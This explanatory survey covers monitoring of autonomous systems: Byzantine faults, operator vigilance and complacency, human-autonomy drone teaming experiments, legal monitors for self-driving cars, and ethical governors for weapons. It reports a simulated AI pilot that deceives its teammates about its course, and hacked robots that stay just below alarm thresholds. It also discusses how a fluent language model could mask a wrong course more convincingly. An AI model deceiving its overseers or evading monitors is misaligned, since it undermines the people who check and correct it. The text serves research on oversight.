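A robot that an enemy has captured or hacked can send false reports, including different ones to different teammates. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement if up to *f* of them may lie in any way. For example, a group needs at least four members to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two.

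A group of three robots cannot reliably agree on an order if one of them lies. Suppose a lead aircraft orders wingman A to search and wingman B to return, and B tells A that its order was "return". Either the leader gave different orders or B is lying, and A can't tell which. With a third wingman, each honest wingman can take the majority of three orders, its own and the two reported by the others. If one wingman lies, the other two still report the leader's real order. If the leader lies, all three wingmen compare the same three orders and reach the same decision.

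The proof assumes that every message arrives within a known time, that members can communicate directly, and that each receiver knows who sent a message. Jamming violates the first assumption, and a robot that poses as several robots violates the last. Digital signatures allow agreement with fewer members, because a faulty member can't alter a signed message it relays without being detected. But a captured robot can still sign false messages of its own. Members can also agree on a false report. If jamming shifts every aircraft's measured position by the same amount, even aircraft that report their measurements correctly will agree on the wrong position.

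When robots only need to combine measurements, they can limit the effect of false reports by discarding extreme values. If every robot receives the same five speeds and at most two are false, the median stays within the range of the true ones. But one false report can still mislead the monitor when other robots have real problems. Suppose sand slows two of the five robots to 4 cm/s, and one of the three healthy robots falsely reports 4 cm/s. The median falls from 10 to 4 cm/s, and the monitor flags the two healthy robots that reported their speeds correctly.

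Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo tried another defence on small laboratory robots. Each robot had to pay digital tokens to submit a measurement, and it earned tokens back if the measurement was close to the group's. Robots that kept sending false values ran out of tokens and lost their influence. Since each measurement is judged against the group's, this defence also depends on an honest and accurate majority. A camera can provide a more independent check, for example by showing that a robot reporting a speed of 10 cm/s is standing still.

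### Untested conditions in combat

Kaminka and Tambe, O'Keeffe, Shefi and colleagues, and Oğuz and colleagues all tested their monitors in simulation. The ModSAF battle simulation and the football matches included opponents, but none of them tried to deceive the monitor. A real enemy could study captured robots, learn the alarm thresholds, and keep a hacked robot's misbehavior just below them. It could also make healthy robots look faulty so that their teammates exclude them.

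Combat would also break several assumptions. Outlier detection fails when most of a swarm is affected at the same time, as can happen with jamming. Oğuz and colleagues leave faults that affect many robots simultaneously to future work. Smoke and darkness make it harder to see what a teammate is doing. A robot that swerves to avoid fire may look like an outlier, and a robot ordered to keep radio silence will send no heartbeats. Losses also reduce the number of robots sending false information that a group can tolerate. A group of seven can tolerate two, but if one robot is shot down, the remaining six can tolerate only one.

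## Experiments on people and machines that monitor each other

People watching Kaminka and Tambe's simulated helicopters quickly noticed failures that the programs piloting them missed. Many designs therefore leave the final check on an autonomous system to a person. But a short simulation full of failures is easier to watch than a machine that works correctly for hours.

### Vigilance, complacency and situation awareness

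In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step per second, and press a key whenever it moved two steps at once. They missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of it happened within the first hour, and coastal patrols can last much longer.

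Operators who have other work to do face a second problem, automation complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it usually works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers caught 33% of the faults that the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only monitored the system caught nearly all of them. The faults were visible to everyone, but busy volunteers stopped looking for them when the system behaved consistently.

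A third problem is the loss of situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator without it may hear an alarm and still not know what to do. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues looked for this loss in a flight simulator at Georgia Tech. Each of the 28 participants, none of them pilots, played an analyst searching a coastline for armed ships hidden among fishing and cargo vessels while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. In one mode, the automated pilot followed a fixed route, and the analyst had to steer the aircraft around the armed ships' weapon range. In the other, a safety filter based on control barrier functions kept the aircraft out of range.

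With many ships to classify, the filter reduced damage to the aircraft, though missions took longer. It also made results more predictable. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the middle half of participants' scores spanned 0.163 without the filter and 0.057 with it. But when several ships' weapon ranges overlapped, the filter sometimes failed because its optimisation problem had no solution. The automated pilot then flew into weapon range without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the analyst noticed and rerouted it.

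After each busy mission, participants answered a question about the ships they had seen. About 70% passed after flying without the filter and 44% after flying with it, but the questions were different. Without the filter, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, and with it, which quarter of the search area had held the fewest ships. The second question may be harder, so the gap may not reflect a loss of awareness. In missions with few ships, awareness was about the same with and without the filter. Agbeyibor and colleagues also cite a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, in which full automation caused more problems than partial automation, and partial automation more than manual control.

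### Why people miss rare failures

People miss more failures when failures are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a search task modelled on baggage screening. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

Part of the reason is that most warnings of a rare fault are false, even with a good health monitor. An operator who has learned from experience to ignore weak signs of a fault will be right on almost every flight, but will also ignore the weak signs of a real fault. Because failures are rare, operators also get little practice in recognising them.

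Experiments can't reproduce rare failures well. If a system fails once per 1,000 hours, a volunteer might watch for months and see nothing, so researchers inject failures every few minutes. The detection rates they measure are therefore likely to be higher than those of an operator at work.

### The remotely piloted aircraft experiments

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and colleagues used a simulated ground station for a remotely piloted aircraft to study teams whose members have to check each other. The navigator plans the route and sends the height and speed limits for each target. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees on its height and speed with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. They communicate only by text chat, and each sees only part of the information. A mission lasts 40 minutes and has 11 to 20 targets.

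| Experiment | Teams | Who played the pilot | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | a participant | whether teammates believed the pilot was software |
| Second | 30 | software, a participant or a trained experimenter | the type of pilot |
| Third | 22 | an experimenter imitating software | the type of failure |
| Fourth | 30 | an experimenter imitating software | the training |

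*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises the first three experiments. It lists 20 teams in the third, while other papers list 22. In the first experiment, all the pilots were human, but teams that believed their pilot was software planned less together and photographed targets less efficiently.

The second experiment included a real software pilot built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. Teams with this pilot scored about the same overall as teams with an untrained human, but they handled the targets less efficiently. Both did worse than teams with an experimenter who asked for information at the right moments. The software could request what it needed but did not anticipate what its teammates needed. Its human teammates also began to rely more on asking for information than on volunteering it. The researchers call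 this entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating spreads to the rest of the team.

### Failures and a cyber-attack

In the third experiment, each team flew ten missions over two sessions, and nine of them contained one automation failure and one autonomy failure. In an automation failure, part of a display went blank for five to seven minutes. For example, the pilot could no longer see the aircraft's height and speed and had to ask the photographer. In an autonomy failure, the supposed software pilot behaved wrongly. It might ask repeatedly for information it already had, fly on before the photographer had taken the picture, or set the wrong height after misunderstanding a message. A team overcame a failure if it still got a good photograph within the time limit.

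*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* reports that teams overcame more automation failures as the missions went on, but fewer autonomy failures. It does not give percentages. Demir, McNeese and colleagues suggest three explanations in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*. A blank display is obvious, whereas odd behaviour by a teammate takes longer to identify. People may also have trusted the software too much and had too little confidence in themselves. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

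*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, describes an experiment in which teams faced a cyber-attack in the last ten minutes of their last mission. The pilot flew towards enemy territory while telling its teammates that it was going somewhere else. To overcome the attack, the navigator or photographer had to notice the wrong course and report it. Teams did this poorly, even though the experimenters had shown navigators the forbidden waypoint during training and told them to raise the alarm if the aircraft approached it. The navigators could also check the course on a map, but the pilot's messages contradicted the map. Each team faced only one attack, after many hours of work, so the result can't separate the effects of deception from those of fatigue.

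### What resilient teams did differently

Volunteering information was associated with better performance in the second experiment. In the third, teams volunteered more and requested less as they gained experience. The eight best teams volunteered information about 1.2 times a minute when nothing was wrong, 1.6 times during automation failures and 2.0 times during autonomy failures. The corresponding rates for the seven weakest teams were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5, so they hardly distinguished between the two kinds of failure. The best teams also doubled their requests during autonomy failures, from 0.8 to 1.6 a minute. Good teams seem to have adjusted all their communication to the problem, rather than just replacing questions with announcements.

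Some of the link between messages and success in these figures was built into the task. The researchers ranked the teams partly by how many failures they overcame, and overcoming most autonomy failures required sending the pilot a correction. The figures therefore don't prove that sending more messages solves failures.

Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, measured how quickly a team changed its pattern of messages, control inputs and aircraft movements after a failure. In the third experiment, teams in which the aircraft's movements changed sooner handled targets more efficiently during autonomy failures. The correlations were about −0.32, so speed of response accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in efficiency. The researchers tested 192 correlations, of which about ten would pass the usual statistical test by chance. In the fourth experiment,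 teams that changed faster were also more likely to overcome the cyber-attack. During autonomy failures, however, the clearest correlation was between slower change and higher mission scores. Scoring a team's resilience in real time would require better evidence.

### What a hidden person can stand in for

Only the second experiment used real software. In the third and fourth, the "software" was an experimenter in another room who followed a script, a method called Wizard of Oz. It lets researchers give every team the same failure at the same moment, which would be hard to arrange with a real program.

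The script contains only failures that the researchers thought of, each with a known solution. The method can show how people respond to a pilot that misunderstands a message, but not how often a real software pilot would do so or what else might go wrong. The first experiment also shows that people treat a human differently when they think it is software. This supports the method, because a hidden person can produce the reactions that people have to machines. But those reactions depend on what participants expect of software, and a student's expectations in 2018 may differ from a drone crew's today.

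### Trust that matches reliability

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its reliability justifies. People who trust a machine too much miss its failures, and those who trust it too little do extra work checking it when it is right. McNeese and colleagues gave the 22 teams a 25-question survey after the fourth and tenth missions. The weakest teams trusted the pilot less than the other teams did, and trust fell over time in all three performance groups.

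A fall in trust may have been a correct adjustment, because the pilot failed at least once in almost every mission. Low trust may also be a result of poor performance rather than its cause, so it does not follow that teams should trust their software more. The survey adapted questions about trust in other people, and *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that surveys designed to measure trust in people or in simple automation may miss what is particular to these teams. A better test of calibration is whether people check the machine more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

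Agbeyibor and colleagues found some evidence of this in their interviews. Participants who had seen the filter fail said they trusted it less. Most said they would let the automated pilot fly in open areas but would be reluctant to trust it with precise navigation near enemy ships, where it had failed.

### Machines that monitor people

A machine can also monitor its operator. A camera can detect fatigue by measuring how much of the time the operator's eyelids are nearly closed. Heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain all change with workload, and an eye tracker shows where a person is looking. These bodily signs usually accompany the state being monitored, but they may stop doing so when the task changes. In 2012 Carryl Baldwin and B. N. Penaranda trained a program to use people's brain activity to tell whether they were doing an easy or hard version of a memory task.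 It was right about 87% of the time on the task it had learned, but only about 45% of the time on a different memory task, where guessing would score 50%.

Gaze has a similar weakness. In the Georgia Tech study, participants spent more time looking at the control station when there were more ships, but their situation awareness did not improve. They looked at the station just as much whether the filter was on or off. If awareness did fall when the filter was on, a monitor that tracked only their gaze would not have detected the drop.

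Drowsiness is even harder to detect outside the laboratory, because drivers wear sunglasses, turn their heads and drive at night. The European Union requires drowsiness warnings in new cars, but to pass the validation tests with drivers, a system only has to detect just over 40% of cases of severe drowsiness on average. Such a system may still prevent crashes, but the absence of a warning would not justify relying on the driver as a backup.

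The objections about consent and privacy are strongest at work, because an employee or soldier who refuses monitoring may lose the job. A heart-rate record collected for safety can reveal an illness, and an employer could use a fatigue score to discipline someone. The EU's car rules limit such uses by requiring drowsiness systems to keep only the data they need, delete it after processing and never pass it to third parties. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not count fatigue as an emotion. The act also exempts military systems, so it does not protect a drone operator in the armed forces. A practical objection is that people who fear how their employer will use the data have a reason to defeat the sensor.

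### Whether the older findings hold for current AI

The ACT-R pilot could malfunction when it received an ambiguous message. A current language model would correctly interpret most such messages, so repeated questions like those in the third experiment should be less common. But a fluent model could generate a more convincing explanation for flying the wrong way, which would make the cyber-attack harder to detect.

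Better software has not eliminated complacency. In a 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, a language model's advice on six written cases. For one group, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the group with correct advice. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that trained professionals accepted some wrong advice, even though errors in half the cases gave them far more opportunity to become suspicious than a patrol operator would have.

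Evidence from real use is more mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising more efficiently, by watching the work and stepping in when needed, or they may be missing errors that a step-by-step check would have caught. The interruption rates can't show which is true without data on how many errors went unnoticed.

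### Displays, training and fewer false alarms

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of training with a control group in the fourth aircraft experiment, with ten teams in each group. In coordination training, the pilot set an example during one practice mission by sending and requesting information early. These teams later volunteered more information relative to what they requested, photographed targets faster and overcame more autonomy failures. In trust training, the experimenters told teams that the pilot was imperfect and that they should persist with it. These teams' trust held up better over time, but they did not perform better than the control group.

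The results did not quite match the researchers' predictions. They had designed coordination training to help with automation failures and trust training to help with autonomy failures. Each group had only ten teams, so the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that practising how to respond to a failure helps more than being warned that failures will happen. The 1993 cockpit experiment is consistent with this, since people monitored better when they kept encountering periods of poor reliability.

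There is less evidence that better displays help. Participants in the Georgia Tech study complained most about the automated pilot's lack of transparency. For instance, the map showed its path as straight lines, so they could not tell why it did not turn at once. These complaints are opinions about what a machine teammate should report, and the study did not test an improved display. Explanations helped the students in the drone study by Tan and colleagues, but the students already knew that something was wrong. The trials at Creech Air Force Base described by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, were closer to real use. Serving drone pilots took part in tabletop simulations in which the system automatically detected cyber-attacks and suggested responses, such as switching from satellite to inertial navigation. The pilots found the detection useful, but some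 reacted in ways the designers had not expected.

Reducing false alarms has a clearer benefit, up to a point. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect warning systems and found that people did worse with a system less than about 70% reliable than with none. Above that level, the warnings helped. But operators of a system that is nearly always right can become complacent, and they get little practice in managing without it. Designers can offset this by inserting simulated failures into the operators' work, as some airport scanners do with images of weapons. Operators must then be able to tell quickly that a failure was simulated, or the drill could disrupt a mission.

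The automated pilot at Georgia Tech had a simpler defect. Its software could detect when the optimisation problem had no solution, a condition for which Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller. With an alarm at that moment, the analysts would have known when to take over and would not have had to watch for a rare failure while classifying ships.

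## Checking actions against the law

Even an attentive operator may not know every law that applies to a machine's next action. Designers can add a legal check that does part of the work of applying the law, using a specification drawn from a statute, a treaty or a commander's orders. This is easiest to try with traffic law, because its rules are public and fairly concrete, and researchers can test them on recordings of thousands of real drivers.

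### Turning a traffic rule into a monitor

The first step is to choose a provision, such as Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, which covers roads with double white lines down the middle. If the nearer line is solid, drivers must not cross or straddle it except in certain cases, such as when they need to pass a stationary vehicle and the road is clear.

The next step is to define the rule's terms in quantities that a car can measure. Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a broken-down van. Its designers might choose these definitions:

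- "Cross or straddle" means that the car's outline overlaps the line by more than 10 cm, the error in its position.
- "Stationary" means that the van has not moved for five seconds.
- "Necessary" means that the van is not just waiting in traffic, and that the car cannot fit past it within the lane.
- "Clear" means that no oncoming vehicle could arrive before the car is back in its lane.

The last definition requires a calculation. If passing the van takes 6 seconds at 5 m/s, the car covers 30 metres on the wrong side of the road. An oncoming car at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) covers 84 metres in that time. A two-second margin adds 28 metres, so the road must be clear for 142 metres. If the sensors reach only 100 metres, the monitor can never confirm that the road is clear, so the car has to wait or ask a person for help.

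The designers then combine the definitions in temporal logic. Without the exceptions for slow vehicles and side roads, the rule becomes "always (if the car is over the line, then it is passing a stationary vehicle, passing is necessary, and the road was clear when it began to cross)". The table compares this version with two simpler ones for cases where the car crosses the line.

| Situation | No exception | Exception for any stationary vehicle | Full exception |
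|---|---|---|---|
| Broken-down van, clear road | violation | lawful | lawful |
| Broken-down van, oncoming car 80 m away | violation | lawful | violation |
| Queue at a red light, clear road | violation | lawful | violation |

Without the exception, the monitor wrongly reports a violation in the first situation. If it can also block the manoeuvre, the car will remain stuck behind the van. If the exception is too broad, the monitor misses two violations.

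Engineers can apply the formula to a recording or to a planned path. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, point out that a monitor that uses only past behaviour can't distinguish a lane change to the right from the start of an illegal overtake. A monitor that also uses the car's decisions can warn it before it breaks the law. Adding predictions of other vehicles' movements gives even earlier warnings but makes the verdicts less stable.

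Engineers can also handle exceptions outside the formula. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes a monitor that first records a potential violation and then checks it against the law and any mitigating circumstances. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) discusses "rulebooks", which rank rules so that a car can break a minor one to obey a major one, for example by crossing a line to avoid a collision. A ranking can cover emergencies for which no one wrote an exception. But it also determines when a car may break the law, so engineers should not be the only people who approve it.

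### Rules without numbers

German law requires drivers to keep a distance "large enough" to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system for checking driving decisions, uses a formula from earlier research for this distance:

distance = *v*²/(2*a*) − *w*²/(2*b*) + *vt*

Here *v* and *a* are the car's speed and maximum braking, *w* and *b* are those of the vehicle ahead, and *t* is the car's reaction time. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s and brake equally well, the first two terms cancel, and a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs a gap of 9 metres. For human drivers, German police use a different measure, a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is 54 metres at this speed. Fines start when the gap is less than half of that, or 27 metres, so a car that satisfies the formula could still be close enough to the vehicle ahead for a fine.

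A formula can also turn a permission into a duty. In China, a driver turning right at a red light may proceed if this doesn't interfere with other traffic or pedestrians. *ROMAN* (2026), a paper on testing driving software, reproduces a formula for this rule from earlier work. If the car is turning right at a red light and nobody with priority is ahead, the formula requires it to be moving within a set time. A cautious car that waits longer would violate the formula but not the law.

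One way to handle vague terms is to write two versions of each rule. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project in which a carmaker, a law firm and a software company helped formalise 111 German traffic rules. One version of each rule detects only clear compliance, and the other only clear violations. For a "sufficient" distance, the first might require at least 50 metres and the second might report a violation below 10. Between those distances, neither version gives a result, and a person has to decide.

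Another way is to infer the threshold from how people drive. Chinese law forbids lane changes that impede other vehicles, without defining "impede". In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied highway recordings to see when drivers braked or swerved because someone had moved in front of them. When both vehicles are travelling at the same speed, their monitor requires a gap of 13.6 metres to the vehicle behind in the new lane. The required gap grows by 3.4 metres for each metre per second that the car changing lanes is slower than the vehicle behind.

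The monitor wrongly flagged 160 lane changes and missed 8 violations in the data the researchers used to set this threshold. That is a lot of false alarms for a law enforcement tool, and the researchers wanted few. They also lowered another threshold, the minimum time to collision with the vehicle ahead, from 2.3 seconds in the 2022 version of the study to 1.8 seconds in the 2024 version, so a lane change that the earlier version judged unlawful could be judged lawful by the later one, even if the law stayed the same.

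### Results on recorded and simulated driving

The Chinese regulations contain 25 articles on driving motor vehicles, which Yu and colleagues divided into 93 rules. They formalised six of the articles and tested them on recordings from four highways and four city intersections.

| Rule | Cases checked | Share flagged as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Highway speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95.1% |
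| Following distance | 18,261 | 84.5% |
| Driving on a lane line for too long | 4,181 | 4.0% |
| Changing lanes too close to the vehicle behind | 3,729 | 18.9% |
| Running a red light | 12,994 | 4.2% |
| Right of way when turning | 5,467 | 1.8% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the first two figures largely to congestion, which kept drivers from reaching the minimum speed or staying 50 metres apart. As with the broken-down van, the monitor needs an exception for drivers who can't reasonably comply. Otherwise it reports so many violations that the dangerous ones are hard to find.

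Formalising rules by hand is slow, so Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to derive requirements from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wording of its requirements scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions against requirements written by people. Any mistakes in them would become faults in the monitor's specification. The researchers also monitored 20 driving systems in a national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. Of these, 85% crossed lane markings illegally and more than half failed to give way properly. These rates do not describe everyday driving, because the organisers designed the scenarios to provoke violations.

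There are few figures on how often monitors' results differ from lawyers' judgments. Jian and colleagues report that experts confirmed all the monitor's results in the field test, but checking reported violations does not reveal the ones a monitor missed. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which tested German rules on recorded driving, found gaps in the law's definitions and left verification of its interpretation by legal experts to future work. A better test would give lawyers and the monitor the same recordings and count the differences, including disagreements among the lawyers.

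Legal checks are useful partly because software that learns from human drivers also learns their violations. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested such a model against the Highway Code's rule on driving at a safe speed. The model complied almost perfectly in most conditions but only 43.6% of the time on icy roads, because the expert drivers it copied did not always comply. Further training with the rule raised compliance on icy roads to 100%.

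A car can obey the law and still be undependable. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a simulated test of traffic signs, one planner trained on the rules obeyed the sign in 96.6% of runs. But in about a quarter of all runs, it obeyed the sign and failed the drive, for example by crashing or leaving the road. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues claim in *No More Traffic Tickets* that an automated vehicle's compliance can be fully controlled unless other road users break the rules. Such a guarantee covers only the formalised rules, which may differ from the law in the ways described above.

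### What software can check in an attack

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objects, and must treat a person as a civilian if they doubt the person's status. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take steps to avoid harming civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons that reduce the harm, giving a warning when circumstances permit, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

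| Rule | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | whether the target is on a no-strike list or outside the permitted area | whether a person is fighting, fleeing or trying to surrender |
| Proportionality | whether the predicted blast reaches a listed building | whether the expected harm is excessive |
| Precautions | whether the identification is recent enough and the fuse is set as ordered | whether a less harmful attack would achieve the same advantage |

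The mechanical checks depend on earlier human work. A no-strike list protects a hospital only if someone has entered the hospital with its correct location. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because databases meant to prevent such mistakes did not have its current address.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first program that reasoned about ethics, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Their "ethical governor" sits between a weapon system's main controller and the weapon. Although it is called ethical, it takes its constraints from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that specify when forces may attack.

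Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, and has a description for people and a logical formula for the program. For example, one prohibition applies if "the target is identified and is close to a cultural landmark". The governor keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. It keeps the rules of engagement in short-term memory because they differ between missions.

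The governor then turns sensor data, maps and intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The perception system gives each identification a certainty, which must exceed a threshold set before the mission. Every time the controller proposes an attack, the governor rebuilds these statements and checks them against the constraints.

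The governor allows an attack only if all the prohibitions are false and at least one obligation is true. An enemy convoy in open country can therefore be attacked only if the rules of engagement require it, for instance through the constraint "enemy convoys must be engaged". If either test fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, and the aircraft resumes its mission.

If both tests succeed, the governor estimates collateral damage, the unintended harm to people and buildings. It begins with the most effective weapon and simulates its release from different positions. It rejects positions that would violate a prohibition, then chooses the remaining position with the least expected harm. A table limits the harm allowed at each of five levels of military necessity, from none at level 1 and a little at level 2 to high damage at level 5. If the expected harm exceeds the limit,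 the governor tries the next weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

This search can miss a less harmful attack because it stops at the first acceptable weapon. In the prototype, a guided bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could harm civilians within 20 feet. If the bomb was acceptable, the governor would not check whether several missiles could destroy the convoy with less harm, though the rule on precautions may require that check.

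The governor permits firing only after all these steps, and only if a commander has authorised lethal force and someone has accepted responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises on this responsibility before the mission. According to the technology writer Paul Hyman, the design would also send military lawyers a message for review afterwards, but Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use it.

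The Georgia Tech team demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which the aircraft could release a guided bomb without damaging either building, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. The governor permitted the attack because the military necessity was level 2.

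These simulations show that the program applied its constraints as written. The team made up the weapon data and the table of acceptable harm for the demonstration, and the simulated aircraft had already identified its targets correctly. The results therefore can't show how often the governor would prevent unlawful attacks in a real war.

### Objections to the governor

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a robot classifies the situation correctly. As with alarms for rare faults, most identifications of a rare target can be wrong. If five of 1,000 vehicles on a road are army trucks, a classifier that mislabels 1% of the others will mistake about ten civilian vehicles for army trucks. Requiring a minimum level of certainty helps only if the classifier is less certain when it is wrong, and neural networks are often too confident in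 their mistakes.

Even with perfect identification, the governor would have to judge proportionality. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) argues that no known ethical governor could make the inference this requires. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and concluded that attempts to translate the laws of war and rules of engagement into software had mostly failed. The governor's table illustrates the problem because it replaces "excessive" with a few levels of harm that someone has to choose.

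Another objection is that the law requires a person to judge. The treaty places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a program can't be responsible for breaking it. In a chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin argues that a human is still involved at the highest level, because the robot must act in support of the mission it is given. In *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, Mark Roorda describes how NATO's targeting process requires humans to decide legal questions before anyone deploys a weapon.

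Earlier human judgement may be enough if the facts don't change. A commander might approve an attack on a road at 2 p.m., knowing that a nearby market opens at 3 p.m. A monitor can check that the weapon stays on that road and stops at 2:45, which keeps it within the conditions the commander considered. But if the market opens early, the commander's judgement no longer applies, and the monitor won't detect this by checking those two limits.

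*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) also warns that the governor could block many legitimate attacks and make the weapon militarily ineffective. For example, the governor is stricter than the law because it prohibits all attacks on hospitals. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts and ignores a warning. Unlike the car stuck behind the van, a weapon that wrongly holds fire may get soldiers killed, although holding fire also avoids wrongly destroying a hospital.

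### Weapons that can only withhold fire

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a more limited machine, the "minimally just" weapon. A person still decides whom to attack, and the machine can only prevent or abort the attack. It checks for a few signs that an attack would be wrong, such as a red cross, a protected building or a person surrendering. It doesn't have to judge proportionality or decide that an attack is lawful. Scholz and Galliott argue that it could save lives even if it misses many violations.

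Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks would hit protected sites. If the machine recognises six of these sites and aborts the attacks on them, four attacks will still hit protected sites. If it also wrongly aborts 2% of the other 990 attacks, the armed force loses about 20 lawful attacks. But people may choose targets less carefully if they expect the machine to catch their mistakes. If attacks aimed at protected sites rise from 10 to 25 and the machine still misses 40% of them, 10 will get through, as many as without the machine.

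An enemy could also exploit the machine by painting red crosses on army trucks. This is a war crime in some circumstances, but the machine may not be able to distinguish a false symbol from a real one. Aborting an attack can cause harm too, because a diverted missile will still come down somewhere else. These problems make the benefit uncertain, but the proposal avoids the hardest objection to Arkin's design because the machine never gives permission to kill.

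Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres make the much stronger claim that sufficiently sophisticated autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. The case for minimally just weapons doesn't depend on this claim. *Warfare* (2026) notes that many countries support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but that opposition from others strengthens the case for regulating them instead. Such regulation could include a rule requiring weapons to recognise protected symbols.

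### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers need to know how it identifies targets, how often it makes mistakes, and where the armed forces expect to use it. They can reject the weapon or approve it with conditions, such as limiting it to the open sea.

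The US research organisation CNA (2021) compiled 565 questions about the legal, ethical and military risks of autonomous systems. Engineers can rewrite each question as a requirement for testing a weapon, and commanders can use the questions as a checklist before an operation. This makes it easier to pass a reviewer's condition on to the people who build and use the weapon.

A legal review covers the expected uses of a type of weapon, whereas a check during use covers one attack, in conditions the reviewers may not have foreseen. For example, reviewers might lawfully approve an armed patrol aircraft for use against warships at sea. If the aircraft follows a warship into a crowded harbour, that approval does not make an attack lawful. A monitor could enforce the reviewers' limit by disabling the weapons near the harbour, but somebody would still have to judge how much civilian harm to expect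 from attacks elsewhere.

A software update can also make a review out of date. If new training changes how the aircraft identifies ships, the error rates the reviewers relied on may no longer be correct, so the state may need to review the weapon again. The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders often can't tell whether reviewers have rejected an autonomous weapon or what conditions they have set.

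## Checking actions against moral principles

A lawful action can still be wrong. A survey drone might film a swimmer in trouble and fly on. In countries with no general duty to rescue strangers, such as England, its owner may have broken no law, but few people would find this acceptable. Conversely, a car may have to break a traffic rule to avoid hitting a child. For armed drones, the policy brief *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics* proposes eight principles of restraint that go beyond what international law requires.

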